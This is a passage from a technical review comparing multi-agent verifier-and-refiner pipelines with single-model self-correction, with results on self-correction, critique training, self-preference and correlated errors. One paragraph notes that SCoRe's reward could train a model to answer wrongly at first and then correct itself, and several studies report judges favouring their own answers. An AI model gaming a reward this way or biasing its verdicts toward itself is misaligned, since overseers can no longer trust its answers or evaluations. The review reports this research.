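The third step is important because weak critiques can make it seem that the refiner can't use feedback. In *RefCritic*, supervised training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B's verdicts on AIME 2025 from 51.8% to 80.6%, but final accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The problem was the critiques, many of which reached the right verdict by poor reasoning or merely restated what the question required. With the same refiner, reinforcement learning on verdicts then raised final accuracy to 18.5%, and a reward for successful revisions raised it to 21.2%.

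A perfect critique used to test the refiner should locate and explain the error without giving the answer, because otherwise the test measures only whether the refiner can copy. A failure on this test also doesn't show whether the refiner needs training or lacks information. If the missing fact is in a document the refiner has never seen, the refiner needs a search tool.

The order of the steps can also hide a weak verifier. When the refiner is very weak, even perfect verdicts raise accuracy only slightly, so a small rise at step 2 doesn't prove that the original verdicts are good. Testing a stronger model as the refiner, with both the original and the perfect reports, would show whether the verifier limits accuracy once the refiner improves.

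Swapping models is also an easy substitute when there are no perfect reports. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) kept a 7B actor and changed the size of its critic on simulated household tasks. Success was 25.4% without a critic, 76.9% with a 3B critic and 82.1% with a 14B one. Most of the benefit came from having any critic, so a much larger one would be hard to justify on cost. However, the actor also learned from its own successful runs, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the critic. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, also kept the proposing model fixed. Adding a critic trained on a teacher's annotations gave better results than leaving the first answer alone.

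For private messages, the test should record leaks and missing information separately. A verifier that detects every leak might stop John's email, but the refiner might then cut so much from it that Sarah learns nothing about the therapy methods.

### Data and cost

Once a developer has built a tree of drafts, critiques and revisions to train either the verifier or the refiner, getting data for the other takes almost no extra computation. Cheng and colleagues' design takes 84 model calls for each training case, or about 33,000 in all, plus the judge's scoring of some 25,000 final replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same tree supplied 2,426 to 3,137 pairs for the verifier and 7,107 to 9,469 for the refiner, depending on b₂. Tuning both adds a second training run and a second set of weights to store and serve.

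Motwani and colleagues reduced the resources this takes by training adapters, small sets of weights added to a shared base model. Using the same weights for every role takes even fewer resources but may reduce accuracy. In *SiriuS*, a single model fine-tuned on all three agents' data scored about seven points lower than separate models did, for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

Reinforcement learning adds to the compute needed to train both components, because they need fresh outputs as they learn. Rewarding a verdict takes one call to the verifier, but rewarding a critique also takes one or more revisions. *RefCritic* therefore starts with only the verdict reward and adds the revision reward later. A developer with a small budget could also start with the verdict reward and stop there if better verdicts were enough.

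### Learning one partner's habits

A verifier learns from the drafts it sees in training, and a refiner learns from the critiques it sees, so each may work less well when paired with a different model. This could explain why, in *SiriuS*, a GPT-4o mini system got worse when its judge and critic were trained but its actor was not, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

*PrivAct* trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on trees they had generated themselves, and trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 1B on trees from Llama 3.1 8B. Leaks fell more for the first two models, by 3.4 and 10.6 points in their best settings, compared with 2.2 for Qwen3 4B and 1.5 for Llama 3.2 1B. Mistral also had the most leaks to remove, so the source of the training data is only one possible reason for the difference.

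Cheng and colleagues found some evidence against narrow overfitting. They placed the trained verifier and refiner in six other arrangements, with extra copies or branches, without retraining them. Average leaks were 1.2 to 4.6 points lower than in the same arrangements with untrained models. They also put single trained components into another group's system, which defends against people who piece together a secret from harmless answers. The system's success rate over 119 scenarios rose from 42.4% to between 44.3% and 46.3%.

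A stricter test would pair each trained component with an untrained partner and with a partner from another model family. If the trained pair does well but neither component improves results with other partners, the developer will have to retrain both whenever one of the underlying models changes.

### Models that can't be tuned

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to closed models, whose weights developers can't change. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, though, and *SiriuS* used OpenAI's for supervised training of both its models. A developer who wants to train on preference pairs or a custom reward would have to check that the provider supports it.

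When the generator and refiner are closed, a developer can still train an open verifier to work with them, though Xie and colleagues' verifier had mixed results with GPT-4o. If the test above shows that a closed refiner misapplies good critiques, training the verifier to write more explicit instructions may help. Alternatively, the developer can keep the closed model as the generator and give its drafts to an open refiner. This is closest to the setup that Cheng and colleagues tested, in which the generator was never trained.

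## How do these pipelines compare with one model that critiques itself?

One model can draft, check and revise by itself, which is usually cheaper and simpler than running separate agents. Comparisons between the two are hard to interpret because a "multi-agent" system can differ from a single model in four ways, and many experiments change several at once. For John's email, the differences would be:

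- **A separate prompt.** After writing the email, the same model gets a new instruction in the same conversation, such as to look for private details.
- **A fresh context.** The same model checks the email in a new conversation, which contains John's request and the draft but none of the work that produced it.
- **Different weights.** Another model, or a fine-tuned copy of the same one, does the checking.
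- **Outside evidence.** The checker can consult something the generator didn't have, such as a record of which clients have agreed to let John discuss them.

A system can have any of these without the others. CRITIC, for example, gave outside evidence to a single model.

### Self-correction without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a separate review prompt alone. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key, as two earlier studies had done. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

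| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, with answer key | Two rounds, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If revision stops once an answer is right, no right answer can be changed to a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. Lucky guesses also count as corrections. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so two different random guesses among the remaining four would fix half the errors on average, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

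Huang and colleagues also questioned a result from *SELF-REFINE*, in which the model had to write text using a long list of words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include every word, but the feedback prompt did. When they put the full requirement in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Revising that output with the original method took seven calls and lowered the score to 75.1%.

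Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the experiments had used biased prompts and too much randomness. Asking a model to "find problems" with its answer suggests that there are some. Liu and colleagues used neutral wording and set the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always chose its most likely next word.

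With these changes, GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.92% to either 76.00% or 76.49%, depending on whether the model gave its verdict before or after its reasons. These percentages are consistent with a test of 1,221 questions, the number Huang and colleagues used, so the gains amount to one question and seven questions. The neutral prompt avoided a large drop in accuracy but barely improved it.

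Temperature can't explain all of the earlier losses either. Huang and colleagues had already set it to zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and both lost accuracy with the default review prompt. The prompt's wording made some difference for GPT-4-Turbo. After one round on GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% with the default prompt, but only to 91.0% with a prompt asking it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. With that second prompt, Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds.

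### Training one model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to improve its own answers without outside help during use. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, which failed in two ways. Some models learned to fix the mistakes in the training examples but not the different mistakes they made after training. Others learned to give their best answer first and then not change it.

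Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. This teaches it to treat the second attempt as a real chance to change the answer.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) on the second. Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1.

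With α = 2, a second answer gets a reward of 3 if it fixes a mistake, 1 if it stays right, and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The total reward over both answers is therefore higher for a wrong answer followed by a right one (3) than for two right ones (2), which could train a model to answer wrongly at first and then correct itself. The results show little sign of this, since first-answer accuracy improved on MATH and fell by only 1.3 points on HumanEval.

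The table converts the reported changes to the repair and breakage rates used here. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash for MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro for HumanEval.

| Benchmark and training | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| MATH, supervised pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
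| HumanEval, none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improves self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Most of that comes from eliminating an 11.2-point drop in accuracy between the first and second answers. After SCoRe training, the second answer beats the first by 4.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the first answer alone reached 61.8% with a single call, so SCoRe's second call added about 2.6 points over that simpler method.

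Training a model to check its answers can also make it better at producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They balanced the second copy's training data between right and wrong solutions and left out problems that the model always got wrong. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per problem and no separate check.

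| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The copies trained to check solved about as many problems and wrote much shorter answers. This fits the results of *MarsRL*, where training shared weights on checking and revising improved the drafts.

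Chen and colleagues also argue that the reverse doesn't hold: training a model to solve problems doesn't make it a better checker. This was clearest for the two smaller models when they judged another model's solutions. The 1.5B model's accuracy as a judge rose by 0.4 points after training to solve and 16.7 after training to check. The 7B model gained 4.4 and 5.0 points respectively, so the asymmetry may shrink as models get larger.

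### Self-correction in newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the unaided test with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In one task, the model had to assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check by substitution. Another task used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The breakage rates below are calculated from the reported counts.

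| Model | Logic, before and after | Logic, breakage | Expert questions, before and after | Expert questions, breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
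| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

Accuracy rose in every row. On the logic task, this was because the models fixed many errors and kept nearly all their right answers. On the expert questions, most models abandoned more than half of their right answers, and their accuracy rose only because they had started with so few. This looks more like answering the questions again than finding mistakes.

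Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easy it was to check the answers in each part of a broad reasoning benchmark. Self-correction tended to help more on the parts rated easier to check. They didn't compare self-correction with using the same compute for fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from the extra calls.

A second check has fewer errors to find in the output of reasoning models because they already check as they work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and searched their solutions for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which had less training in reasoning.

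Lu and colleagues measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If 60% of solutions are right and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. Qwen3 and DeepSeek had almost no gain when checking their own solutions. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at checking answers from other model families but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The experiments tested accepting and resampling answers, but not revising them.

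### What a fresh context adds

A model may fail to fix an error in its own output that it could fix in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests this by presenting the same error either as the model's own work or as someone else's, and calls the shortfall on the model's own errors a "blind spot". *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the shortfall averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models already had the ability to correct their own errors.

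Moving the draft to a new conversation can also help a model judge it more accurately. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged the correctness of code less accurately when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when they saw it in a fresh context.

The advantage is smaller in some tests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were correct.

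| What the reviewer saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The text only, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The full history | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The full history and its own first review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review with the full history could easily be due to chance. Song reported a significant advantage in the first version of the paper, but withdrew that claim after excluding one set of reviews whose records couldn't be verified. The experiment may also understate the benefit of a new session, because Song planted the errors and the model had never argued for them.

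*VETR* (Ma, Ai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the verifier and the generator need different histories. Its system edits three-dimensional scenes by writing programs. The generator changes the program, and the verifier compares the resulting image with a target. By default, the generator keeps its 24 most recent messages, while the verifier starts fresh each time. The researchers changed one feature at a time on 280 tasks and measured how far the final images were from their targets.

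| Change | Increase in content error | Increase in pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier share a memory | 12.7% | 23.7% |
| No visual verifier | 6.6% | 28.2% |
| Generator keeps only three messages | 48.5% | 79.0% |

Sharing a memory between the generator and verifier hurt results about as much as removing the verifier. Cutting the generator's own history hurt them far more, so a fresh context helps with checking but can hurt revision. A refiner that starts fresh should at least receive the task, the draft and the critique, as it does in MALT.

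### What a second model adds

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, isolated the effect of changing the verifier's weights. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad problems, and each verifier checked those solutions in a separate call. If a verifier rejected a solution, Gemini revised it once.

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Repair rate | Breakage rate | Tokens per problem |
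|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | – | – | – | – | 668 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58% | 85% | 35% | 19% | 6% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 56% | 2% | 25% | 0% | 3,511 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,353 |

Gemini found more of its own errors than gpt-oss-20b did, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. When revising, it kept 15 of those 18 answers and made the other three wrong. A refiner that followed critiques more closely would have made more right answers wrong. The main advantage of gpt-oss-20b was that it rarely rejected a right answer.

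The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the 6-point gain with self-review was not, nor was the difference between the two reviewers. The experiment can't show whether gpt-oss-20b helped because it was different from Gemini or because it was better at judging these problems, though Llama's result shows that using a different model isn't enough by itself.

Lu and colleagues' larger study supports using a different model as the verifier. The gains from verification were generally largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families, and they shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when those answers resembled their own.

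### Errors that models share

A second model can't catch a mistake it would also make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even from different companies.

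Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself and accepts the draft if the answers match. Suppose also that it gets half of the generator's failed questions wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of these shared failures, the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong drafts. If the questions had four options and wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept about 17%.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were also correlated, at 0.77 on average, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

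These tests mostly used questions with fixed options or probability forecasts. A verifier that must examine each step of an argument could catch an error even if it would have given the same answer itself, so the correlations don't directly show how many errors a pipeline would miss.

### Preference for a model's own output

A model might also accept its own draft because it favours its own style or reasoning. This preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answer may be the best one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore uses tasks with known answers to separate justified preference from harmful preference. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to favour their own answer when it was wrong. Having the model reason before giving its verdict reduced the problem.

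*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how models rank their own medical answers with how other models rank the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, which almost never put its own answer first. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. A pipeline whose verifier is a smaller model from the same family as the model that wrote the answer may therefore keep most of the bias.

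Some of the evidence for self-preference may come from uncertainty in the judge. A judge that can't distinguish the better of two answers will often pick the wrong one, which looks like bias when that answer is its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures this effect by having judges choose between comparable answers that they did not write. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant after accounting for it.

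Tanveer's self-reviewer was too strict with itself and rejected a third of its own right answers. Self-preference is therefore a reason to test a verifier on the generator's drafts, but not to assume that every model will be too lenient with itself.

### What outside evidence adds

Changing the prompt, context or weights produces another model judgment, but outside evidence can add information that none of the pipeline's models had. Ma and colleagues tested this with a part of VETR that runs each program and records which edits took effect and which later code overwrote. It uses those records to build and test corrected programs without calling a language model. On 27 harder tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, this lowered pixel error by 41.8% and required up to six extra program runs per submission.

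A second agent isn't necessary for this kind of help, since Claude Opus 4.5 could correct its own actions once it had FormalJudge's feedback.

### When both get the same compute

Many of the gains from pipelines are measured against a single call. For example, MALT's untrained pipeline, which beat a single call, used three. More calls don't guarantee better results. With Qwen2.5-7B, two calls beat five agents on GSM8K.

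Huang and colleagues compared debate and majority voting more fairly. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each GSM8K problem for up to two rounds, while majority voting used as many independently sampled answers as the debate generated.

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) extended the comparison to five multi-agent designs, using questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The multi-agent systems had to split theirs among their agents.

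At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 38.0% for debate and 37.6% for a chain of agents that solved the question in steps. At 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, the single agent scored 29.0%, while debate scored 37.0% and the chain 36.4%.

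Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the message that one agent passes to the next. If M is made only from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Passing on a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

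The inequality compares what an ideal reader could infer from C and from M, but real models don't use all parts of their context equally well. Tran and Kiela expect separate agents to become competitive when the context is long, noisy or misleading, because a good summary can then be easier to use than the original. The inequality doesn't apply to a verifier that adds outside evidence, since its message contains information that wasn't in C.

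Most verifier-and-refiner pipelines should lose less information than the chain Tran and Kiela tested, because a refiner that sees the question and the whole draft misses only the reasoning the generator didn't write down. None of the five designs has both a separate verifier that checks a finished draft and a refiner that then rewrites it.

The budgets also weren't exactly equal. In a single call, Gemini's visible reasoning often stopped well short of the requested limit, while several calls together produced more. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question first helped the Gemini models, but helped the others less reliably.

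Training can reverse the result, making revision more accurate than independent sampling. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues compared a vote over 32 independent answers with a vote over 16 answers that a SCoRe-trained model had each revised once. Independent sampling raised accuracy by 7.4% and revision raised it by 10.5%. With Wu and Raghunathan's trained verifier, revision also did better than the same number of fresh drafts. Neither result shows that revision would do better in an untrained pipeline.

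Stronger generators may also reduce the benefit of a loop. VIGA, an earlier scene-editing system with a generator and a verifier, had clearly beaten a single attempt by GPT-4o. When Ma and colleagues ran VIGA with GPT-5.6-luna, its pixel error was only slightly lower than a single attempt's, and its content error was higher. With Qwen3.8-27B, both errors were higher. VETR still beat a single attempt with both models, which suggests that better evidence can help even when looking at the image again no longer does.

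### Conditions that favour each design

The table assumes that the developer can measure repair and breakage rates on a sample of real drafts.

| Condition | Design to try first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can check an answer directly against the task, as in a logic puzzle | One model that revises its own answer | Stav and colleagues |
| The developer can train the model, and the training tasks have known answers | One model trained to check and correct itself | Kumar and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
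| The answer is short, and compute is limited | One model with a larger reasoning budget, or a majority vote | Tran and Kiela; Huang and colleagues |
| The draft comes from a long conversation | The same model, with a fresh context for checking and the full history for revising | Ma and colleagues |
| The generator already checks its work at length | A capable verifier from another model family | Lu and colleagues |
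| Most drafts are right, and self-review raises many false alarms | A verifier from another family that rarely rejects right answers | Tanveer |
| Different models tend to make the same mistake | Outside evidence, such as a search, a program run or a formal check | Kim and colleagues; *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* |
| Quality is a matter of judgment | A verifier from another family, tested against human ratings | *The Judge Is Not Impartial* |
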